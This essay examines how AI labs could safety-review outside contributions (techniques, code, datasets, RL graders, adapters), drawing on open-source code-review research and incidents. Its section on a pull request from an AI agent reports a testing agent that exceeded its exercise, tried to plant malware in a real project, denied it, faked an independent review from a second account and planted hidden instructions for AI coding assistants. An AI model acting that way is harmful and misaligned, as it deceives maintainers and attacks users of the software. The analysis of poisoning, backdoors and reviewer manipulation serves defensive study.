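# Safety review of outside contributions to AI models before a lab adopts them

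## What outsiders contribute to a model, and how it reaches a lab

Labs, the companies and research groups that build large AI models, take methods from papers, import open-source software, train on text and code that other people wrote, and sometimes start from a model that another group trained. A contribution is anything from outside a lab that changes how the lab trains its model or how the model behaves. In a safety review, a lab checks whether a contribution would make the model more dangerous or less reliable, by accident or by design, before adopting it.

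Open-source software has a long-established process for reviewing outside contributions. An outsider submits a proposed change, called a pull request. A maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes and is responsible for them, reads it, runs tests, and either merges or rejects it. It is an open question how much of this process would work for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). Labs that keep their models closed publish very little about how they vet outside work, so most of the public evidence comes from open-source projects, published incidents, and experiments on models that anyone can download.

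### How a lab makes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and are learned in training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The Chinese lab DeepSeek pretrained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens, using an optimiser, Muon, that came from published work.

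Pretraining produces a model that continues text. The lab then fine-tunes the model to make it useful, training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. Finally, the lab deploys the model by putting it into a product or releasing the weights. Settings in the software that runs the model can still change its behaviour at this stage.

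Between stages the lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, and each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes such a chain at Meta. The researchers started from Llama 2, a general model, and trained most sizes on 500 billion more tokens, mainly code. They then added a stage on long documents and finished with about 5 billion tokens of instruction-following. In that last stage they mixed in some of the earlier code and ordinary text to keep the model from getting worse at what it could already do. Such a loss is called a regression, which means that something that worked, or was safe, before a change is worse after it.

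The chain matters for review because later stages inherit what earlier ones put in. By the time anyone notices a bad pretraining dataset, deleting it is no longer enough, because its effects are somewhere in the weights and the model has since gone through several more rounds of training.

### Five kinds of contribution

A published technique is the simplest contribution for a lab to adopt. The lab's engineers can check the mathematics, examine and repeat the reported experiments, and write their own implementation. The inventor has no control over that implementation, but the method may still have an undiscovered flaw, or work in the inventor's setting and not in the lab's.

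Imported code is different because the lab runs what the outsider wrote. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models with downloadable weights, lists PyTorch, a framework for training neural networks, along with Triton and Flash Attention, which speed up the computation. A reviewer can in principle read every line of such software, but there are a great many lines, and each package depends on others. A package's maintainers also keep some control that the inventor of a technique lacks, because they write the next version, and a lab with automatic updates installs that version without reading it.

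Training datasets are too large for reviewers to read in full. The main code dataset for Code Llama took up 859 gigabytes. Reviewers can sample the data, remove duplicates, filter for known hazards and ask where it came from. Most of the people who wrote that code never submitted anything to Meta, so they are contributors only in a loose sense, but their work shaped the model. Because labs collect work that nobody submitted to them, an attacker can use data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples where a lab will collect them. The attacker needs no further access once training is over. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, whoever owns those addresses can change the contents after the review and before the download.

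An RL environment is a set of tasks with an automatic grader, used for reinforcement learning. A reviewer can read it like ordinary code, but needs to know which behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour the grader's author never thought of, and reading does not reliably show that. In an in-house example, Rozière and colleagues had a model write tests for about 52,000 programming questions, generated ten solutions to each, and kept the first that passed as training data. A careless test would have let a wrong answer into the training set with no human looking at it. An outsider who supplies a grader likewise decides what counts as success. After the lab accepts the environment, that definition keeps shaping the model for as long as training runs, and a supplier who also hosts the environment can change it midway.

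Finally, a lab can take in weights, either as a whole model or as an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights (often of a type called LoRA) that changes how a base model behaves. The lab can train them further or use model merging, which combines the weights of several models by arithmetic without more training. A reviewer can check the file format, see which parts of the model differ from the original and test the result, but nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. The contributor can't change the lab's copy afterwards, but whatever they trained into the weights comes with it. That could include a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose, called the trigger.

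Outsiders may still be able to change a contribution that is easy to inspect. Code is easy to read, but its developers keep releasing new versions, while weights are nearly unreadable but never change after delivery.

### One contribution from start to finish

The best-documented case of an outside idea reaching major models began on Reddit. The idea concerned the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In 2023 many open models had windows of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and extending them was hard. *How LLMs Scaled from 512 to 2M Context* (Arora, 2025) reproduces measurements by a group at Meta showing that a model with 7 billion weights could use only about 2,560 tokens after 10,000 steps of plain fine-tuning for a window of 8,192.

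The obstacle is how these models represent position. Most use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each token's internal vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Pair $d$ rotates by $\theta_d = b^{-2d/|D|}$ per position, where $|D|$ is the length of the vector and $b$, the base, is normally 10,000, so later pairs rotate more slowly. The model uses the fast pairs to distinguish neighbouring tokens and the slow pairs to track distance across the document. Beyond the trained length, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

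That Meta group and a developer known as kaiokendev independently came up with the first fix, position interpolation. It stretches the window by a factor of $s$ by dividing every position by $s$, so the longer text fits within the range of positions used in training. This slows all the pairs equally, including the fast ones, which makes the order of nearby words harder to distinguish.

In mid-2023 a Reddit user called bloc97 posted an alternative to a forum for people who run models at home: leave the positions alone and change the base to

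$$b' = b \cdot s^{|D|/(|D|-2)}.$$

With this base, the fastest pair turns exactly as before, the slowest turns $s$ times more slowly, and the rest fall in between. The post called the method "NTK-aware", after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. The method required changing three lines of code and no retraining. As evidence, the post included a graph of how well one small model predicted the text of 40 long prompts, plus a notebook for trying the method. According to the post, bloc97 had worked out the formula over lunch, had no resources to test it with fine-tuning, and expected fine-tuning to improve the results further.

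That expectation did not hold up. On the blog of EleutherAI, an open research group, the developers of the follow-up method reported that NTK-aware scaling beats position interpolation on an unmodified model but does worse after fine-tuning on long text. A fix soon appeared, first as a pull request on GitHub, where programmers share and review code.

Labs adopted NTK-aware interpolation without waiting for the academic version. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which describes Alibaba's Qwen models, calls it "one of the key techniques" used and cites bloc97 by username. The Qwen developers also used a dynamic variant, which adjusts the stretch to the length of the current text and also first appeared on Reddit.

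It is less clear whether Code Llama adopted bloc97's method. Rozière and colleagues raised the base of the model's rotary position embeddings from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and fine-tuned on sequences of 16,384 tokens, after which the model stayed stable on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. This is mathematically the same kind of change as bloc97's NTK-aware scaling, but they say in a footnote that bloc97 proposed the approach "concurrently to our work", which makes it a parallel discovery. In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) nevertheless count Code Llama among the models that use NTK-aware scaling. The numbers fit Meta's account somewhat better. For the fourfold extension that Meta trained on, and attention vectors of Llama's usual length of 128, bloc97's formula gives a base of about 41,000, not 1,000,000. Many histories of the method list Code Llama as an adopter, but on the published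 record only Qwen's adoption in 2023 is certain.

YaRN, introduced by Peng and colleagues, combined the Reddit ideas into one method. It counts how many full turns each pair makes within the original window. For Llama models, pairs that make more than 32 turns stay as they are, pairs that make less than one get the full slowdown of position interpolation, and those in between get a partial slowdown that grows as the number of turns falls. YaRN also slightly rescales the attention scores, which govern how much each token draws on the others. Fine-tuning then takes less than about 0.1% of the original pretraining data. The paper's contact addresses begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", the names under which the NTK-aware and dynamic methods had appeared on Reddit, so by then the pseudonymous posters had an institution, Nous Research, behind them. *YaRN* went through peer review for ICLR, a leading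 machine-learning conference, in 2024. Qwen had already released models built on YaRN's predecessor in 2023.

The method has since spread widely. OpenAI used YaRN to extend the gpt-oss models to 131,072 tokens. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists it for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found a YaRN factor of 16 and an original length of 65,536 tokens in the configuration that ships with DeepSeek-V4's weights, which together give the advertised million-token window. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* documentation lists the same two numbers.

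Adopters also found limits that the original post could not have mentioned. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three recipes for Mellum 2, a smaller model, which applies YaRN only to the layers that attend to the whole text, because raising the base everywhere had disturbed other layers that were already working. The report credits this selective approach to Google's Gemma 3 and to OLMo 3, an open model. Qwen recommends YaRN for Qwen3.5 on inputs beyond 262,144 tokens but warns that the usual implementations may hurt performance on shorter ones, so users should switch it on only when they need it.

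This contribution is a relatively easy test case for review because it fits in one equation, labs could reimplement and measure it, and bloc97 kept no control over anybody's model. The weak point was the evidence, since the post's forecast about fine-tuning was wrong and only a lab that ran its own comparison would have found out.

Every confirmed adopter in this history released its weights, which is partly why the history could be written. A closed model comes with no configuration file for outsiders to read. Even open releases leave much out. OpenAI's account of how it built gpt-oss names YaRN, PyTorch, Triton and Flash Attention but does not describe how OpenAI checked any of them. It describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on another open model, gives the proportions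 of each category of data but not the names of the datasets. OpenAI disclosed more about the outside advice it received on its safety testing. The gpt-oss card has separate lists of the recommendations OpenAI implemented and those it did not adopt. A similar list for outside code or data would answer many of the questions that now require guesswork.

### The proposal to build models like open-source software

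Qwen's engineers took bloc97's idea and built it in themselves. In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel argued that outsiders should contribute more directly, by submitting changes to the model itself. Raffel wrote in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, that pretrained models "are never updated". A group releases one, people use it as it is, and eventually a better one replaces it. If the programming language Python had stayed frozen at its first release, it would lack Unicode and thousands of bug fixes.

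Raffel wanted a community to maintain a model the way one maintains Python. Contributors would need a way to make small updates, such as adapters, because ordinary training changes every weight, which makes each update as large as the model. Maintainers would need a way to combine updates that people made at the same time, and averaging the weights was a reasonable start. Users could see from the version number how much had changed. A "patch" release would alter few weights and come with a promise of no significant loss on supported tasks, while a "major" release could replace the model outright.

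Raffel found testing the most difficult part. A maintainer of ordinary software runs a set of automatic tests, but people judged pretrained models by fine-tuning them on dozens of separate tasks, which is far too expensive to repeat for every proposed change. Raffel also described a harder problem, citing the software researcher Christian Kästner, which is that the challenge is whether a model is "acceptable", not whether it is "correct". The article sets out a plan for cooperation among well-meaning people and does not mention malicious contributors, so anyone who adapts the plan for safety has to account for them.

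Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2023) built *Git-Theta*, an extension for tracking changes to a model in Git, the program in which most software projects record their history. Git treats a checkpoint as a single file, so it stores the whole checkpoint again when even one weight changes. Git-Theta stores only the parameter groups that changed, which are the separate tables of numbers that make up a network. When two contributors have altered the same group, the user can keep either version, discard both or average them.

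The team tried it on T0 3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained an adapter on one task, fine-tuned two copies of the resulting model on two other tasks, one each, and merged the copies by averaging. Saving the adapter step took 0.27 gigabytes, compared with 11.4 using the standard tool for large files. The whole history took 41.5 gigabytes compared with 57, a smaller saving because full fine-tuning changes every weight. The new tool was also slower, taking more than fourteen minutes to add the first model, while the standard tool took under two and a half.

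In software, a diff shows line by line how the new version of a file differs from the old one, and a maintainer can usually work out from it what the program will now do. Git-Theta's diff lists which parameter groups a contributor added, removed or modified. A reviewer could use it to catch an adapter that modified layers it shouldn't have, but not to learn how the new values affect the model's behavior. Git-Theta treats tiny numerical differences as no change, though Kandpal and colleagues note that even such a difference could in principle alter the model's predictions. They write that checking the outputs directly would be intractable, because in the worst case it means evaluating the model on every possible input.

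Frontier labs have not adopted the wider vision. The strongest models of 2026 each come from a single company, and outside ideas still reach them mostly through papers that the lab's own engineers turn into code, as happened with Muon in DeepSeek-V4. Combining specialist models did catch on, but DeepSeek trained all of its specialists itself and combined them through further training, without averaging in outsiders' weights. InstructLab, a later project from IBM and Red Hat, accepted pull requests from the public, but only for training material.

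### Five premises

The argument for borrowing open-source review does not depend on Raffel's community. A lab might make every decision itself and still review an outside dataset or adapter as a careful maintainer reviews a pull request. That review protects people only if five things are true of the contribution. These conditions depend on one another. For example, a lab cannot undo a harmful change if its tests never detected the harm or if its records do not show which change caused it.

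1. Changes can be read. A maintainer who reads a diff can often see a mistake, and sometimes malice, before the code ever runs. This plausibly holds for a technique like bloc97's and for modest amounts of code. For weights, Git-Theta's list of altered groups is about as far as a diff goes.

2. Someone answers for them. Many software projects require sign-off, a named person's recorded statement that they vouch for a change. The NTK-aware method arrived under a pseudonym, which did little harm, since anyone could check the formula. A pseudonym on an adapter is more worrying, because there the reviewer has much less to check and leans harder on trust.

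3. They can be staged and undone. Staged merging moves a change through increasingly consequential versions of a project, with a check before each move, so that a fault surfaces while few people depend on it. If one gets through anyway, a programmer can usually remove the offending lines. A lab can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but it then loses all the training it has done since, good and bad together.

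4. Tests reveal damage. A regression test is one that a project runs before and after a change to see whether anything got worse. In the Git-Theta experiment, training T0 3B on the first task slightly lowered its score on another. The team could see this because they were already measuring the second task. Harm that nobody thought to measure would have gone through, and an attacker would aim for exactly that.

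5. Their origin can be verified. Provenance is the verifiable record of who made something, from what sources and by what process. Software projects can sign their releases and log every change. For a technique the record may hardly matter: Meta and the developers of YaRN describe Code Llama's debt to a Reddit post differently, and the model is no less safe for it. For data and weights, which a reviewer cannot fully read, it may be the best evidence available, and published accounts of training data often stop at broad categories.

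## Reading the change before accepting it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the project. Paul, Turzo and Bosu describe the usual routine in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021). The author uploads the changed files with a description, and a tool shows reviewers the old and new versions side by side. The reviewers comment on particular lines and the author uploads revised versions until the reviewers approve the change or the author abandons it. The practice developed from the more formal code inspections of the 1970s, in which reviewers met to go through the code together.

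Testing means running the software and checking what it does, so it finds a fault only if someone thought to try an input that triggers it. A reader may notice a fault that no test covers, but may also overlook it. An audit examines code that a project already uses, often covers far more than one change, and often brings in outside specialists. It can find faults that reviewers missed, but by then people depend on the code, and a lab may already have trained a model with it.

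### How often reviewers notice security defects

Nobody knows what share of security defects reviewers catch, because some of the ones they missed are still undiscovered. Paul and colleagues instead compared defects that reviewers caught with defects they missed in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They started from 404,878 reviews dating from 2011 to 2019. They searched the reviewers' comments for 105 security-related words and read the results by hand, which left 516 reviews in which someone had pointed out a real vulnerability. For the missed defects, they traced 239 security bugs that the project had fixed later back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

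The caught and missed vulnerabilities came from different searches, so the 58% that were caught (516 of 890) doesn't measure how often review catches vulnerabilities. The differences between the two groups are more useful. Reviewers tended to catch problems they could see within a few lines, such as an unsafe function or a miscalculated buffer size. They tended to miss problems that depended on a lot of surrounding code, such as how long a resource stays in use, and problems that are hard to see without running the program, such as poor checking of input.

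The team also fitted a statistical model to 18 features of each review. Given one successful review and one failed one, the model correctly distinguished them about 91% of the time. Reviewers were more likely to miss defects when a change touched many directories or a file with a long history of edits. They were less likely to miss them when the review took longer or when the developers had often reviewed each other's work. Surprisingly, developers who had done more reviews missed more defects. Perhaps the busiest reviewers get the hardest changes, or have the least time for each one. An observational study can't easily separate those explanations.

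In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change containing two vulnerabilities. The change leaked sensitive information through an error message and used a weak cryptographic algorithm. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and asked the other three to look for security problems. One of those three also got a general checklist, and another got a short one tailored to the two flaws.

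Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities. Adding a checklist, even the tailored one, brought no significant further benefit. Braz and colleagues take this as evidence that reviewers miss security problems largely because they aren't thinking about security. An earlier experiment of theirs supports this explanation, since many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once told it was there. A survey of developers, *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), also supports it. Most respondents did not mention security at first but, when asked, said they considered it.

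Telling the reviewer which harm to look for is easy advice for a lab to follow, though I expect the effect to be smaller in daily use.

The participants reviewed a single change that contained flaws, whereas a maintainer may read hundreds of clean changes between two bad ones. Reading also takes a lot of work. Braz and colleagues cite *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) for the point that it can take several reviewers to find one vulnerability.

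### The "hypocrite commits"

The defects in these studies were either accidents or flaws that researchers gave volunteers to review. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tried something closer to an attack, without the maintainers' knowledge.

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu asked whether an outsider could get a security flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, through a patch that looks helpful. They called such a patch a "hypocrite commit" (a commit is a recorded change). It fixes a real but minor bug while completing a more serious flaw. The other parts of that flaw are already in the code, so a reviewer who looks only at the changed lines sees a reasonable fix.

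The researchers prepared three such patches, each under five lines, and emailed them to kernel developers under false identities. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) wrote that, as a safeguard, they would point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, ask the maintainer not to apply it, and send a correct one. They wrote that maintainers in all three cases confirmed they would not go ahead with the flawed patch. The paper concluded that introducing vulnerabilities this way was "practical".

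Wu and Lu also estimated how often kernel reviewers catch use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. For the years 2015 to 2020, they counted the patches that maintainers had blocked because of such a bug, then divided by the total of those patches and the ones that got through and were later found to contain one. The baseline catch rate was 56.6%. It fell to 19.4% for bugs involving concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and the reader has to imagine how they might interleave. Wu and Lu call these figures upper bounds because some bugs that got through are still unknown, but any blocked patches their search missed would make the true rate higher. The lower rate for concurrency bugs fits the Chromium OS results, where reviewers also did worst when the problem lay outside the lines they were reviewing.

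The row over the experiment started in late 2020, when Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter, and grew much bigger the next spring. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, another Minnesota researcher posted a buggy patch on April 6, 2021, and kernel developers questioned and rejected it within two days. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, accused the group of experimenting on reviewers again and banned the university from contributing. But the April patches came from a separate bug-finding project, as the researchers explained in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). The kernel community later accepted that the researchers had sent them in good faith.

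By then the developers no longer trusted anything the university had sent them. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board organised a second review of 435 accepted commits and called on more than 80 developers to help, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the reviewers judged 349 commits correct and 39 incorrect and still in need of fixing. Later commits had already fixed another 25. The remaining 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group or were removed at the author's request.

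We may learn more about review from these numbers than from the experiment. The 39 and the 25 together make 64 faulty commits, about 15% of the total. Their authors meant well, and maintainers had approved all of them.

Accounts of the experiment conflict. The board's timeline, quoted by Machek (2021) on the kernel mailing list, lists five patches from August 2020. According to LWN, as reproduced in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, one was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake, and another was valid because an attempt to plant a bug in it had failed. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, "though the reasons for rejection were not always the bugs in question".

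That is hard to reconcile with the paper's account, in which maintainers approved the patches and the researchers stepped in to stop them. The university eventually accepted a version close to LWN's. Its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of them valid, and says the review process stopped them. Cook (2021), a member of the board, thanked the university for the clarification. The count of three real bugs is also open to dispute. In *Looking back at the UMN episode*, a kernel reviewer who posts as error27 (2021) says he found other bugs in one of the patches, and that the planted one wasn't a bug because another part of the program kept the memory in use.

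So the experiment didn't show whether kernel review catches planted flaws. Reviewers turned down some of the patches, but for unrelated reasons, and three patches would be too few to settle the matter anyway. Viro (2021), a senior kernel developer, thought that review had "very real problems" and that the data could have been useful if the paper had provided any. Gleixner, another senior developer, agreed and added that people had long known kernel development was understaffed. The researchers withdrew the paper.

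Labs can learn as much from the April patch as from the August ones. Experienced maintainers could tell that it was bad, but not whether its author was malicious or careless. A reviewer can reject a change without knowing which, but deciding what to do about the contributor's earlier work is much harder, and in this case it took more than 80 people.

### A pull request from an AI agent

In July 2026 an AI agent acted as a malicious contributor to a real project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two such networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from those of public use.

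In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test and reached the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used in 35, took two. Most came from one connected line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the counts are weak evidence of how often either model would behave this way.

That agent mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise and opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with malicious code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the person who noticed as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student with no role in the project. Demir publicly warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, altered the code and kept pressing for a merge. It then posted from a second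 account, claiming to have reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) shows from AISI's technical report that the agent used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

Demir told Reuters that the two replies made him doubt his own reading. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help assess it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request. The attempt lasted about 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), and AISI found no evidence that it caused harm.

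Review worked here, but only narrowly. A bystander raised the alarm, and AISI writes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The false endorsement left the code unchanged but nearly persuaded a reader who had judged it correctly to change their mind. A project that counts approvals has to know that they come from different people. It also has to tie each approval to an exact version of the code, because a contributor can replace the code during the argument, as this one did.

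Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that only "luck and manual review" stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. The backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils had already reached a release when somebody noticed it. The known attempts would not include any that succeeded unnoticed.

### Reading data, graders and weights

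All of this concerns code, the kind of contribution that people are best at reading. A dataset is also readable text, but it is far too large to read in full. At 1,500 characters a minute, one person reading nonstop would need about 1,100 years to finish the 859 gigabytes of Code Llama's main code dataset.

Reviewers therefore read samples. If a fraction $p$ of the examples is bad and a reviewer reads $n$ of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad example is

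$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad example, a random sample needs a size $n$ of about $3/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of examples that are bad. If one in a hundred is bad, the reviewer has to read about 300 examples, which takes an afternoon. If one in a hundred thousand is bad, the reviewer has to read about 300,000. Sampling can therefore show that a dataset is generally sloppy, but it is unlikely to find a few planted examples. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad example on sight, and someone poisoning a dataset will try to make that difficult.

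The grader in an RL environment is usually short enough to read in full, but its mistakes can be hard to spot. A grader has to judge whatever the model produces, so its faults resemble the poor input checks that Chromium OS reviewers tended to miss. The model being trained will also try far more outputs than a reviewer can imagine, so it makes sense to have a second person, or another model, try to cheat the grader before training starts.

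Reading a weight file tells a reviewer little beyond its format and which layers changed. Making the contribution smaller helps much less than it does with code. For example, a LoRA adapter can change a layer's 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, about 16.8 million numbers, by adding the product of two thin tables. If these are 16 numbers wide, they hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the original, but a person who read every one would still not know what the model will do. A contributor can also plant behaviour in weights that ordinary tests miss, so a clean-looking file and good test scores don't establish that the contribution is safe.

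### One skill in four forms

Suppose an outside group has found a way to make a model better at repairing programs that crash, but the method has an unintentional flaw. In training, the group counted any edit that stopped the crash as a success. Many programs contain safety checks that halt them on purpose when something is wrong, and deleting such a check also stops the crash, so the model has learned to do this sometimes. Whether a lab's reviewer notices depends heavily on the form in which the lab receives the skill.

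If the change comes as a paper, the scoring rule is probably described in one sentence. A reviewer who asks how a model could exploit the rule has a fair chance of seeing the flaw within minutes. The main danger is that the paper omits the rule, because then the lab's engineers have to write their own and may introduce the same flaw.

If the change comes as a patch to the lab's training code, the reviewer can still read the rule, but it is now a short function among several hundred lines. The function does what its description says, so nothing in it looks like a bug. The reviewer must also check the rest of the patch, because the lab will run it on its own machines.

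If the contribution is a dataset of 200,000 example repairs, the rule no longer appears anywhere in it. If 1% of the repairs delete a safety check, a reviewer who reads 300 at random can expect to see about three of them and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But each is labelled as a successful repair, so a reviewer in a hurry may well agree with the label. If a malicious contributor had planted just 20 bad repairs, the same sample would have only a 3% chance of including any.

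An adapter contains no rule or examples for the reviewer to read. The reviewer can try it on some broken programs and look at the repairs, but will find the flaw only if one of those programs crashes because of a safety check. The adapter is also the most convenient of the four offers, since the lab could use it the same day.

A lab can recover some of the lost readability by working from the contribution's sources instead of accepting the finished patch or adapter. Its engineers can write their own version of a patch from the paper, as Qwen's did with bloc97's formula. For an adapter, the lab can ask for the data and the training script, inspect both, and train its own. This keeps anything that existed only in the contributor's file out of the model.

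Rebuilding a contribution from its sources takes engineers' time and computing power, and the result may not match the original. The contributor also has to hand over the sources, which may be private or belong to someone else. Rebuilding an adapter usually takes a modest amount of computing power. Rebuilding a whole pretrained model means repeating the pretraining, and a lab able to do that has less reason to want the outside model.

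Retraining also leaves much unchecked. In the crash-repair example, a lab that accurately reimplemented the scoring rule would reproduce its flaw. Bad examples that the sampling missed will have the same effect in the lab's training run as in the contributor's. Retraining also doesn't show whether the contributor tampered with the file, since two training runs seldom produce exactly the same numbers even without tampering. It protects the lab because the lab uses its own copy and discards the contributor's.

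### AI systems as reviewers

Maintainers are short of time, and AI models read quickly and don't get bored, so maintainers could hand them some of the reading. The models can probably do part of it. An agent that can write a working fix for an unfamiliar project, as Mythos 5 did, can presumably read one too, and Claude helped Demir confirm what he had seen. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, developers who had missed a vulnerability often found it once somebody told them it existed. This suggests that a model could help by flagging suspicious lines for a human reviewer to judge, even if its own verdicts were unreliable. However, too many false alarms would use up the attention it was supposed to save.

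Using an AI reviewer adds a weakness, because a contribution can contain instructions addressed to the reviewer. The agent in the AISI incident also posted a bug report with hidden text meant to manipulate the developer's AI coding assistant, and left a fake message telling other agents that its pull request had approval. A model that reads outside contributions should therefore be unable to merge them or access passwords and other secrets, and its approval should count as just another comment.

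In recent tests, models have done poorly at judging whether a research idea is good, which is a different skill from spotting a bad line of code. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and two scored near chance and one scored below it.

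With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best original score is at the edge of that range, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model has its preferences backwards. The gap between 60% and the human estimate is probably too wide to be luck. Newer models did no better, even though they were stronger at most other things.

The task resembles a lab's first look at a technique in a paper, when there is nothing to run yet and the reviewer has to judge whether the idea is sound. It is less like reviewing a patch, because the models saw no diff, could not run code, and faced no attempt to hide anything from them. They also had to pick the better of two proposals, while a maintainer has to decide whether a single change is acceptable. A model that scores low on TASTE could therefore still be very good at finding security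 bugs. But a low score is a reason to keep a person in charge of judging whether the scoring rule makes sense, which was the most important question in the crash-repair example.

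## Sign-off: who answers for a change

A lab that keeps a person in charge of judging a contribution also has to record who that person was and what they vouched for. In this record, the sign-off, the signer may be stating that they had the right to submit the code, that they think it is sound, or that they decided to let it in.

### What the Linux kernel's tags mean

Linux kernel developers submit patches by email, and a patch may pass through several maintainers before it reaches Linus Torvalds, who leads the project. Along the way, people add tags to the patch's description, each with a label and a name. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines each tag precisely.

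The basic tag is Signed-off-by. A developer who adds it agrees to the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short legal statement. The developer certifies that they wrote at least part of the change and have the right to submit it under the project's licence, that they built it on earlier work whose licence allows this as far as they know, or that they are passing on, unmodified, a change they received from someone who could certify one of these things. Developers must use a known identity and accept that the record will stay public indefinitely. Each maintainer who passes the patch along adds another Signed-off-by, so the list shows the route it took.

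The DCO doesn't mention whether the code works or is safe. Somebody who writes a backdoor from scratch can sign it truthfully. Other tags cover the technical side:

| Tag | What the named person states | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | They wrote the change or have the right to pass it on | Whether the change is any good |
| Acked-by | They have looked at the change and accept it | Whether they looked at all of it |
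| Tested-by | They ran it successfully in some environment | How it behaves anywhere else |
| Reviewed-by | They did a technical review and know of no issue that should keep it out | Whether it will do what its author intended |

An Acked-by tag often comes from the maintainer of the affected code, and may cover only the part of a patch that touches that code. The person merging the patch sometimes turns an informal "looks good" into an Acked-by. A Reviewed-by tag takes more work, because the reviewer must have sent any concerns to the author, found the answers satisfactory and judged the change worthwhile. Even then, the reviewer expressly gives no guarantee.

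None of these tags gives anyone authority to merge. Anyone who has done the review can offer a Reviewed-by tag, and the maintainer decides how much weight to give it. A tag from a reviewer known for being thorough normally makes a patch more likely to be accepted.

The crash-repair adapter from the previous section could collect a full set of truthful tags and still be dangerous. Its contributor has the right to share it. An engineer tries it on fifty broken programs and it fixes them. A reviewer reads the training script but doesn't notice that the scoring rule rewards deleting safety checks. A lab that borrowed these tags would need to add another, in which a named person states which harms they looked for, how they looked, and what they found.

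It would also need a stricter rule about new versions. Kernel authors carry Tested-by and Reviewed-by tags forward when they revise a patch, but should remove them if the patch has changed substantially. Reviewers can read a code diff to judge whether a change is substantial, but they can't do this with a retrained adapter, so the safer rule is that any new version of the weights loses its approvals.

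### How XZ Utils gained a second maintainer

The kernel's tags help people keep track of each other's work, but they rely on those people being honest. One of the two maintainers of XZ Utils, a widely used set of file-compression tools, was dishonest.

Lasse Collin had designed the XZ file format with others in the 2000s and still maintained the software, unpaid and mostly alone. On October 29, 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a harmless patch. More patches followed, and they look fine in retrospect, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Schneier, in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, quotes a report that the same account had also replaced a function in the libarchive library with a less secure one in 2021, and that nobody noticed at the time.

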